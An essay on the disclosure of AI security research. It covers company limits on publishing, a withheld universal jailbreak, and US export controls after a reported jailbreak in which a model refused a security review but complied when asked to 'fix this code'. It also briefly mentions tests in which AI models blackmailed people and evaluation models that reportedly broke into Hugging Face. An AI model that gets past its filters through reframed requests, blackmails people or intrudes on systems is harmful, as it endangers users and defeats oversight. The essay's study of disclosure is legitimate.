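A Financial Times report of 1 April 2025 cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and that it had become harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. *On closed door AI safety research*, a forum post about what AI companies withhold, adds from the Financial Times report that researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish.

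Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions blocked papers in which Google's own models did worse, and others on weaknesses in the models of its competitor OpenAI. DeepMind blocked some papers on other companies' vulnerabilities to avoid appearing "hostile", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. This is a little surprising, since a company that only wanted to look better than its rivals would be glad to publish their flaws. DeepMind may have expected its rivals to respond by publishing flaws in Google's models.

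DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, since a company can publish a lot of research and still block a paper because it would embarrass somebody.

An embargo that protects a commercial advantage lasts the full six months even if there is no flaw to fix. This differs from coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher delays publication to give a developer time to fix a flaw and has no reason to wait once it is fixed.

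All these articles rely on one newspaper report, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. Carlini's post supports the claim that approval had become harder, although he could have been one of the seven scientists. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily. The stricter process is therefore well established, but the claims about particular kinds of blocked paper are based on what the scientists told the newspaper.

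### How an employer's approval differs from peer review

An employer that refuses to approve a paper blocks it from every venue before anyone outside the company has read it. A conference reviewer has less power, because a rejected author can revise the paper, send it to another conference or post it online. Rando's advice not to write another jailbreak paper has even less force, since people can ignore it. An employer may also have money at stake in its decision, whereas conferences try to keep people with such conflicts of interest from reviewing.

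Outsiders can count only the papers that companies release, so published totals don't show how many papers a company stopped. Google's *AI responsibility update* (2025) reports more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits OpenAI with 64 AI papers and Anthropic with 62 up to March 2025, after adjusting for shared authorship.

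Suppose a company's researchers carry out 20 studies comparing its model's security with a rival's, and each model comes out ahead in 10. The company approves all 10 favourable studies and 3 of the others, so readers see 13 studies, 10 of which (77%) favour the company. A second company whose model really is more secure than its rival's might carry out 13 studies, get 10 favourable results and publish them all, and its published record would look the same as the first company's.

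If the first company also held back studies of its rival's weaknesses, as DeepMind reportedly did, the comparison could be fairer. Approving 3 studies of each company's weaknesses would leave 6 published studies, split evenly. But readers would never learn about the other 14, and customers of both companies would keep using products with weaknesses that researchers had already found.

Former employees could reveal some of what was stopped, but their contracts may discourage them. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that DeepMind staff in the UK were objecting to clauses that barred them for life from criticising the company. One employee said that even if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction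 to former employees and had removed the part covering them from new contracts (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026). Staff wanted it removed from existing contracts too.

These clauses are separate from the approval of papers, and nobody has linked them to Carlini's decision to keep the details private. But they make it harder to learn about refusals from the people who experienced them.

### The case for company control

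A company has some good reasons to read its employees' papers before publication. A working attack on a product could harm the people who use it, and the company often knows better than the author which systems share the flaw and how long a fix will take. Employees can also see unreleased models, private data and the details of safeguards. A company that couldn't control what they published would probably show them less, and their research would suffer.

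Carlini's "open by default" principle allows exceptions, so it permits some of this. He argues in *Why I attack* that the right time to disclose depends on the kind of vulnerability. With some flaws, nearly all the possible damage has already happened, and waiting only lets more people start using the vulnerable system. But he accepts that a researcher perhaps shouldn't publish an exploit that would get someone killed.

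Trade secrets are a harder case, because the same research can make a model both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and then helped turn language models into profitable chatbots. A commenter on *On closed door AI safety research* makes a similar point about methods for supervising AI systems, which make up much of the companies' safety research and also help them build better models. Publishing such work may give competitors something valuable. This is a weaker reason to withhold a paper that only shows how a product fails, because competitors can't build much with that.

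### The case against company control

A few months before Carlini left, Google itself made one of the best arguments against secrecy. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Venables (2024), a security executive at Google Cloud, described how a Google team found previously unknown vulnerabilities in Vertex AI, the company's platform for building AI systems. The team then found similar ones at another large cloud provider and reported them to that provider, and Google published the research. Venables argued that if companies keep quiet about flaws they have fixed, the same flaws are more likely to survive on other platforms.

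Engineers could repair the Vertex AI flaws, so Google could fix them before publishing. A jailbreak often has no complete fix, so a company that publishes only after a repair may never publish some of the research that other developers most need. To publish without a complete fix, the company would have to decide whether other developers' need to know outweighs the help to attackers, and it would be judging its own product.

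Secrecy can also mislead governments. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) points out that several major policy documents treat peer-reviewed research as a source for governing AI. It argues that in most of machine learning, researchers have to disclose more when a claim has larger consequences, but that for claims about the safety of the most advanced models, they often have to disclose less as the consequences grow. The paper is about the evidence behind published claims, but unpublished results make the problem worse because governments can't ask for evidence from studies they don't know exist.

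Companies also have reason to withhold more information than is good for the public. One commenter on *On closed door AI safety research* recalled that many news articles vilified Claude after Anthropic published tests in which its Claude models blackmailed people. A company that ran the same tests without publishing them would have avoided the bad press. The post cites a 2025 study which found that self-driving car companies kept crash data to themselves partly because knowledge about safety gave them a competitive edge.

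Strict rules may drive researchers away too. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and some researchers said they had left DeepMind for that reason, but the number who did is unclear. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, according to figures Nolan obtained from the data company Zeki. Zeki's researchers thought the publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive. Current and former employees also mentioned low morale, rivals' cash offers and the chance to own shares in a company about to go public.

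### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

Carlini went to Anthropic, initially for a year. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from the founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they shared his views on publishing security research. By his account, Anthropic doesn't publish its work on training the best models and designing products, but does publish safety research, because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He cautioned against trusting any company completely, admitted he had received "some special treatment", and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances.

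He wrote this description of the policy as a newcomer, before he had tried to publish anything under it. He stayed longer than planned, and was still an Anthropic employee when Wilson and Gray (2026) spoke to him in April 2026 for *Feature Interview*. That suggests the arrangement suited him, though he could have had other reasons to stay.

Anthropic has published unflattering security research. In its two papers on filters, it admitted that an early version refused far too much ordinary traffic and that attackers had broken a later one. Both papers also presented improved filters, so they showed the company's progress as well as its failures.

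Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models have been fairly open too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of them, but he found that the August 2026 report contained alarming information the company didn't have to disclose (Zvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). His favourable judgement assumed that Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

Anthropic doesn't publish everything. In its *Voluntary commitments*, it promises only to share "some" of its findings on emerging risks. *On closed door AI safety research* reports similar accounts from two Anthropic researchers, one asked in late 2023 and the other more recently. The second said that staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. This mundane reason probably explains much of the unpublished research at any company.

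The evidence on OpenAI is thinner and mostly second-hand. The same post cites a former employee, Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished. A former policy researcher said that hurdles to publication kept increasing, and that it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, had mostly been free to publish, but OpenAI has since disbanded that team. But OpenAI did disclose in its safety documentation that AISI had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6's safeguards.

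DeepMind has published research on how hidden instructions can manipulate its Gemini models. SecurityBrief UK describes an automated system that DeepMind built to keep attacking Gemini and find its weaknesses. So DeepMind doesn't block every paper about its products' flaws. But this research came with a plan for reducing the danger, and a paper that offers a remedy is presumably easier to approve than one that only reports a failure. This evidence doesn't show how DeepMind treats papers that offer no remedy.

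An outsider with access to unpublished material could help settle such questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had this kind of access for risk reports. For one review, Anthropic showed it five passages left out of the public version and some internal monitoring results, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Someone with similar access to companies' decisions on security papers could publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them without revealing any security flaws.

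### Doubting the field and defending publication

Carlini gave up a good job over the freedom to publish, even though he thinks the field has made very limited progress. He could reach that judgement only because other people had published their defences, often with code. If a company had developed Sabre and used it privately, customers might have relied on it until a criminal found the flaw.

Slow progress is also one of his reasons for openness. If researchers already knew how to build robust models, a company that kept its findings secret would do less harm. Because they don't, each group needs to learn from the others' failures.

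Carlini's complaint about press-release language also follows from his criticism of the field. In 2020 he wrote that he would rather see people do something incremental well than submit incorrect "groundbreaking" results. Inventors who want to impress reviewers already have a reason to exaggerate, and a company that wants to protect a product gives them another.

The two views are still in some tension. If most papers in the field add little, a company that stopped a few at random would do little damage. But a company has the strongest reason to stop a paper that shows a widely used product failing, which is the kind of practical result Carlini has asked the field to produce.

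## A jailbreak withheld from publication in July 2026

Independent researchers don't need an employer's approval to publish, but they may still decide against it. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for breaking the safeguards of new AI models, usually posts jailbreaks publicly. On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced one that supposedly worked on all leading models, but withheld the method, citing the political climate and a wish to avoid "more model bans".

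A year earlier, Pliny had publicly announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-OSS instead of submitting it to the company, as Dataconomy (2025) reported. OpenAI had released GPT-OSS, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, in August 2025 and offered $500,000 in a contest for people who reported new risks in them. In June 2026 Pliny also claimed to have "liberated" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, according to SecurityWeek.

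Outsiders can't check the July claim without the method. Part of it is easy to believe, since AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. The claim that a single technique works on every leading model is stronger, and FAR.AI's program found no universal attack in July for two of the four models it tried. No developer appears to have confirmed the jailbreak since, and Pliny doesn't appear to have released it.

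### The export controls of June 2026

Pliny was presumably thinking of what had happened to Anthropic six weeks earlier. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong filters and was open to everyone. Only a small group of partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, to find and repair software flaws.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatening criminal and civil penalties. The letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer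 whose script tested the service every minute, lost access just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

Harvard Law Review points out that the order raises the unsettled legal question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

Anthropic and the administration both say a reported jailbreak preceded the order, but they describe it differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials say Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

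The officials also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to their concerns. A source close to the company replied that the government gave no details in its first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave Congress a third account in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said that no interagency review took place, because this kind of letter doesn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

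The reported jailbreak therefore almost certainly prompted the order. It is less clear whether the jailbreak would have been enough to prompt it without the quarrel over Anthropic's response. Senator Mark Warner suspected other motives and, in remarks quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic.

### "Fix this code"

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the models code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then turned the results into scripts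 for testing the repairs, which took several more manual steps.

Moussouris thinks this wasn't a jailbreak. Defenders find flaws, fix them and check the fixes every day, and she argues that nobody can remove this ability from the model without making it worse at repairing software.

The same report alarmed officials, perhaps understandably. A good test of a repair tries the attack and checks that it now fails, so the same script may succeed against a program that nobody has repaired. Fable 5's filters had also allowed something close to what they had just refused, and Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without those filters. An official who couldn't quickly reproduce the finding had some reason to be cautious.

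But the finding was apparently minor. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration. If that result is right, attackers could still get everything in the report elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris, who had read the report, also thought other leading models would find the same bugs. The open letter against the controls, signed by dozens of security experts, is weaker support, because Moussouris said the colleagues who signed it with her hadn't yet read the report.

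Even a mistaken order harmed defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the two models set back the cyber capabilities of US allies. A letter of 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models end up with the wrong people. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

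By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that this is the harm she had predicted. She adds that attackers can use foreign models or models with downloadable weights instead.

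### Whether publication would have led to another ban

The June episode only partly supports Pliny's decision. Amazon's researchers hadn't published their report, and Moussouris believed in mid-June that she was the only outside expert who had read it. Pliny had publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5, but neither the company nor the officials gave that as the reason for the order. The controls followed a private report, so keeping a jailbreak off social media doesn't protect a model from such controls if someone tells the government.

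Telling only the developer might not protect it either. In the settlement, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. That promise is sensible, but a researcher who worries about bans can no longer assume that a confidential report to Anthropic will stay within the company.

Researchers would also have struggled to predict from a jailbreak's seriousness how the government would react if they published it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July although AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in it that were apparently worse than anything in Amazon's report. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they didn't follow the process in the president's June executive order.

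Other news made people nervous in late July. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, OpenAI's evaluation models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and members of Congress proposed an AI "kill switch" law within 48 hours. Separately, a federal judge had ordered the deletion of published research on attacking iPhones, on the ground that it revealed trade secrets. A public jailbreak that worked on every leading model could easily have become part of the debate over these events.

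Pliny's fear was therefore reasonable, even though there is little evidence that publication itself causes bans. Researchers normally withhold an attack because criminals might use it, but Pliny was worried about how a government would react.

### When publishing a flaw makes people safer

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to think about the more usual reason. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics responded with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments also apply to AI.

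They suggest comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers little if they would have found the method anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders a lot if they didn't know about the problem, more people start working on a solution, and an effective solution exists that can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it. With jailbreaks, this may be a large group, because copying one can take almost no skill.

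Disclosing software bugs does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the bug completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the bug themselves, so keeping it secret doesn't protect users for long.

Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only simple remedy was to replace the whole system, which someone would have had to do by hand in every building.

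### A bug with a patch and a weakness without one

The effect of publishing a flaw depends heavily on whether it can be patched. Suppose attackers who found a flaw on their own carry out one successful attack a day, and publication raises this to ten. The developer needs 30 days to patch the software bug, and every user then installs the patch at once. The model weakness has no fix. The total attacks over a year are as follows.

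| What the researcher does | Software bug | Model weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 300 | 3,650 |
| Tells the developer, publishes after 60 days | 30 | 3,110 |
| Tells nobody | 365 | 365 |

For the bug, coordinated disclosure is far better than either alternative. The 60 days give the developer time to finish the patch, so when the details are published, attackers can use them only against people who haven't installed it. Even if 5% of systems remained unpatched, there would be only half an attack a day after publication, compared with one a day if nobody ever told the developer.

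The deadline also matters, although the table doesn't show it. A developer who knows when the details will be published has a reason to finish the patch before then.

For the model weakness, the same delay prevents only about 15% of the attacks. Nobody can use the time to protect against the weakness, so publication on day 60 does as much damage per day as it would have done at the start.

Publication might still help people defend themselves in other ways. Users could keep sensitive work away from the model, and other developers could watch for the attack. Let a be the daily number of attacks under secrecy, b the number after publication if nobody defends against them, and d the share that these other defences stop. Publication then leads to fewer attacks than secrecy if

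b × (1 − d) < a.

If there were one attack a day under secrecy and ten after publication, the defences would have to stop more than 90% of the ten for publication to reduce successful attacks. If most attackers already knew the method and there were eight attacks a day under secrecy, stopping more than 20% would be enough. The case for publishing an unfixable weakness therefore depends mostly on how many attackers already know about it, which the researcher usually can't find out.

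Most jailbreaks fall between a bug that can be patched and a weakness with no fix. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a technique for all users at once, which is even quicker than sending out a patch. If Anthropic's 99% figure held up after publication, only one attempt in a hundred would get through, and publishing after a delay would be safe enough in this case.

But the figure covers only the reported technique, and people can also use a published explanation to make variants. If more than one attempt in ten got past the new filter, publication would again be worse than secrecy.

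Most of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples concern people using AI against society, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. Such attacks are hard to stop because people can't easily give up trusting a familiar voice. A flaw in the model itself, by contrast, is closer to an ordinary software flaw, because a developer can at least respond to it.

They tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and would do so more often than in computer security. They left out other benefits of open science, such as faster discovery and the chance for outsiders to hold laboratories to account. A publication that makes attacks slightly easier could still be worthwhile if it helps other researchers understand why models fail.

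Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, and should ignore the common argument that someone else would soon publish the same thing. By that standard, the possibility that someone else might discover and publish Pliny's technique does not justify publishing it first. But if the rule were to keep all such jailbreaks secret, the field would know much less about its worst failures.

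Pliny's announcement, which left out the method, probably changed little for defenders or attackers. Defenders already knew that universal jailbreaks existed, so it hardly worked as a warning, and without the method they had nothing to test. Attackers learned only that a search might succeed.

### Disclosure rules written for AI

Some organisations have begun to adapt the rules of coordinated disclosure. Transluce, a nonprofit, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be clearly undesirable, give malicious people real help in causing harm soon, and have a specific, workable fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about these vulnerabilities first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree on a longer period and the developer is making an honest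 effort to fix the problem.

For behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception and manipulation of users, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It asks whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether the public would be better off knowing at once. If a chatbot is encouraging delusions, for example, a two-month delay would mostly keep its users from choosing a safer one.

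This fits the calculation, because the delay applies where the developer can use it. The policy is less clear about jailbreaks. It lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but many of them have no complete fix, so they may not meet the policy's definition. Transluce can also withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when nobody can patch the affected models. A jailbreak like Pliny's could therefore fall under either the 60-day rule or this exception, depending on whether blocking one technique counts as a fix.

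If several companies' models share a flaw, the policy allows Transluce to inform other developers who could be affected. This matters a great deal for a technique that works on every leading model, because if a researcher tells only one company, only that company's users benefit.

Developers' terms can prevent this kind of sharing. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological threats. Participants must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept Anthropic's judgement of what their jailbreak is worth. They may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Anthropic may use or publish whatever participants submit.

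A reward with such conditions is better than no reward, and a company has good reason not to disclose a method for getting its model to help with biological weapons. But the ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. A participant would need Anthropic's agreement to warn a rival company whose model had the same weakness, and other researchers couldn't learn from the repair.

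OpenAI's comparable programme was narrower. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes it as limited to about three months, to GPT-5.5 in a single product, and to approved applicants, who were again under a non-disclosure agreement.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that researchers outside these programmes have no safe way to report jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* provides a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. After the June episode, Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5. However, having a channel does not by itself commit Anthropic to act on a report or to take no action against the person who sent it.

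### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who test models without permission may be breaking the companies' terms of service. According to Stanford HAI, leading companies' terms prohibited independent safety research, and researchers risked a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

A safe harbour is a commitment not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules, including rules on disclosure. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues called on companies to promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can end a research project by closing the account it relies on.

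Longpre and colleagues later also proposed a standard form for describing flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than traditional security bugs, and a way to pass each report to every developer it might affect. For a jailbreak that works on many models, such a system would be much better than separate bounties with separate secrecy agreements.

Part of this has happened. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It is voluntary, so it protects researchers only when they test the systems of organisations that have adopted it.

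None of these protections addresses the reason Pliny gave. A safe harbour protects a researcher from the company, but Pliny feared that the government would take models away from everyone else. To remove that fear, researchers would need to know in advance how serious a flaw must be before a government acts.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for this purpose, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a hacking jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to what other tools can do gets a 0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would presumably get a 0, a result that would favour Anthropic,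 which drafted the scale.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives a technique the highest score for ease of access once it is public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is a fair measure of the immediate danger, but a company using the scale could lower its apparent risk by persuading researchers to keep jailbreaks confidential, even if the weakness remained. The draft partly guards against this by letting assessors raise the level when a fix is unlikely soon.

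### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Keeping a universal jailbreak secret can prevent harm by denying the method to people who could use it but couldn't have found it. It can also give developers time to improve their filters, and defenders time to repair software before attackers reach it. Even a few months might be enough. These benefits are much larger if the researcher tells the developers privately, because otherwise they have to search for a weakness without knowing what it is.

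But secrecy also hides the weakness from customers, regulators and other defenders, as it does when a company blocks a paper. If researchers fear that a government will overreact to bad news, the government will hear less of it and make its next decision with poorer evidence.

Researchers can disclose that a jailbreak exists without publishing the method. OpenAI's safety documentation, for example, disclosed that AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards without teaching readers how to do it. An independent researcher can't easily do the same, because the public has less reason to believe an unverified claim. If a trusted body could confirm such claims privately and publish the result without the method, it would be easier for someone in Pliny's position to report a flaw.
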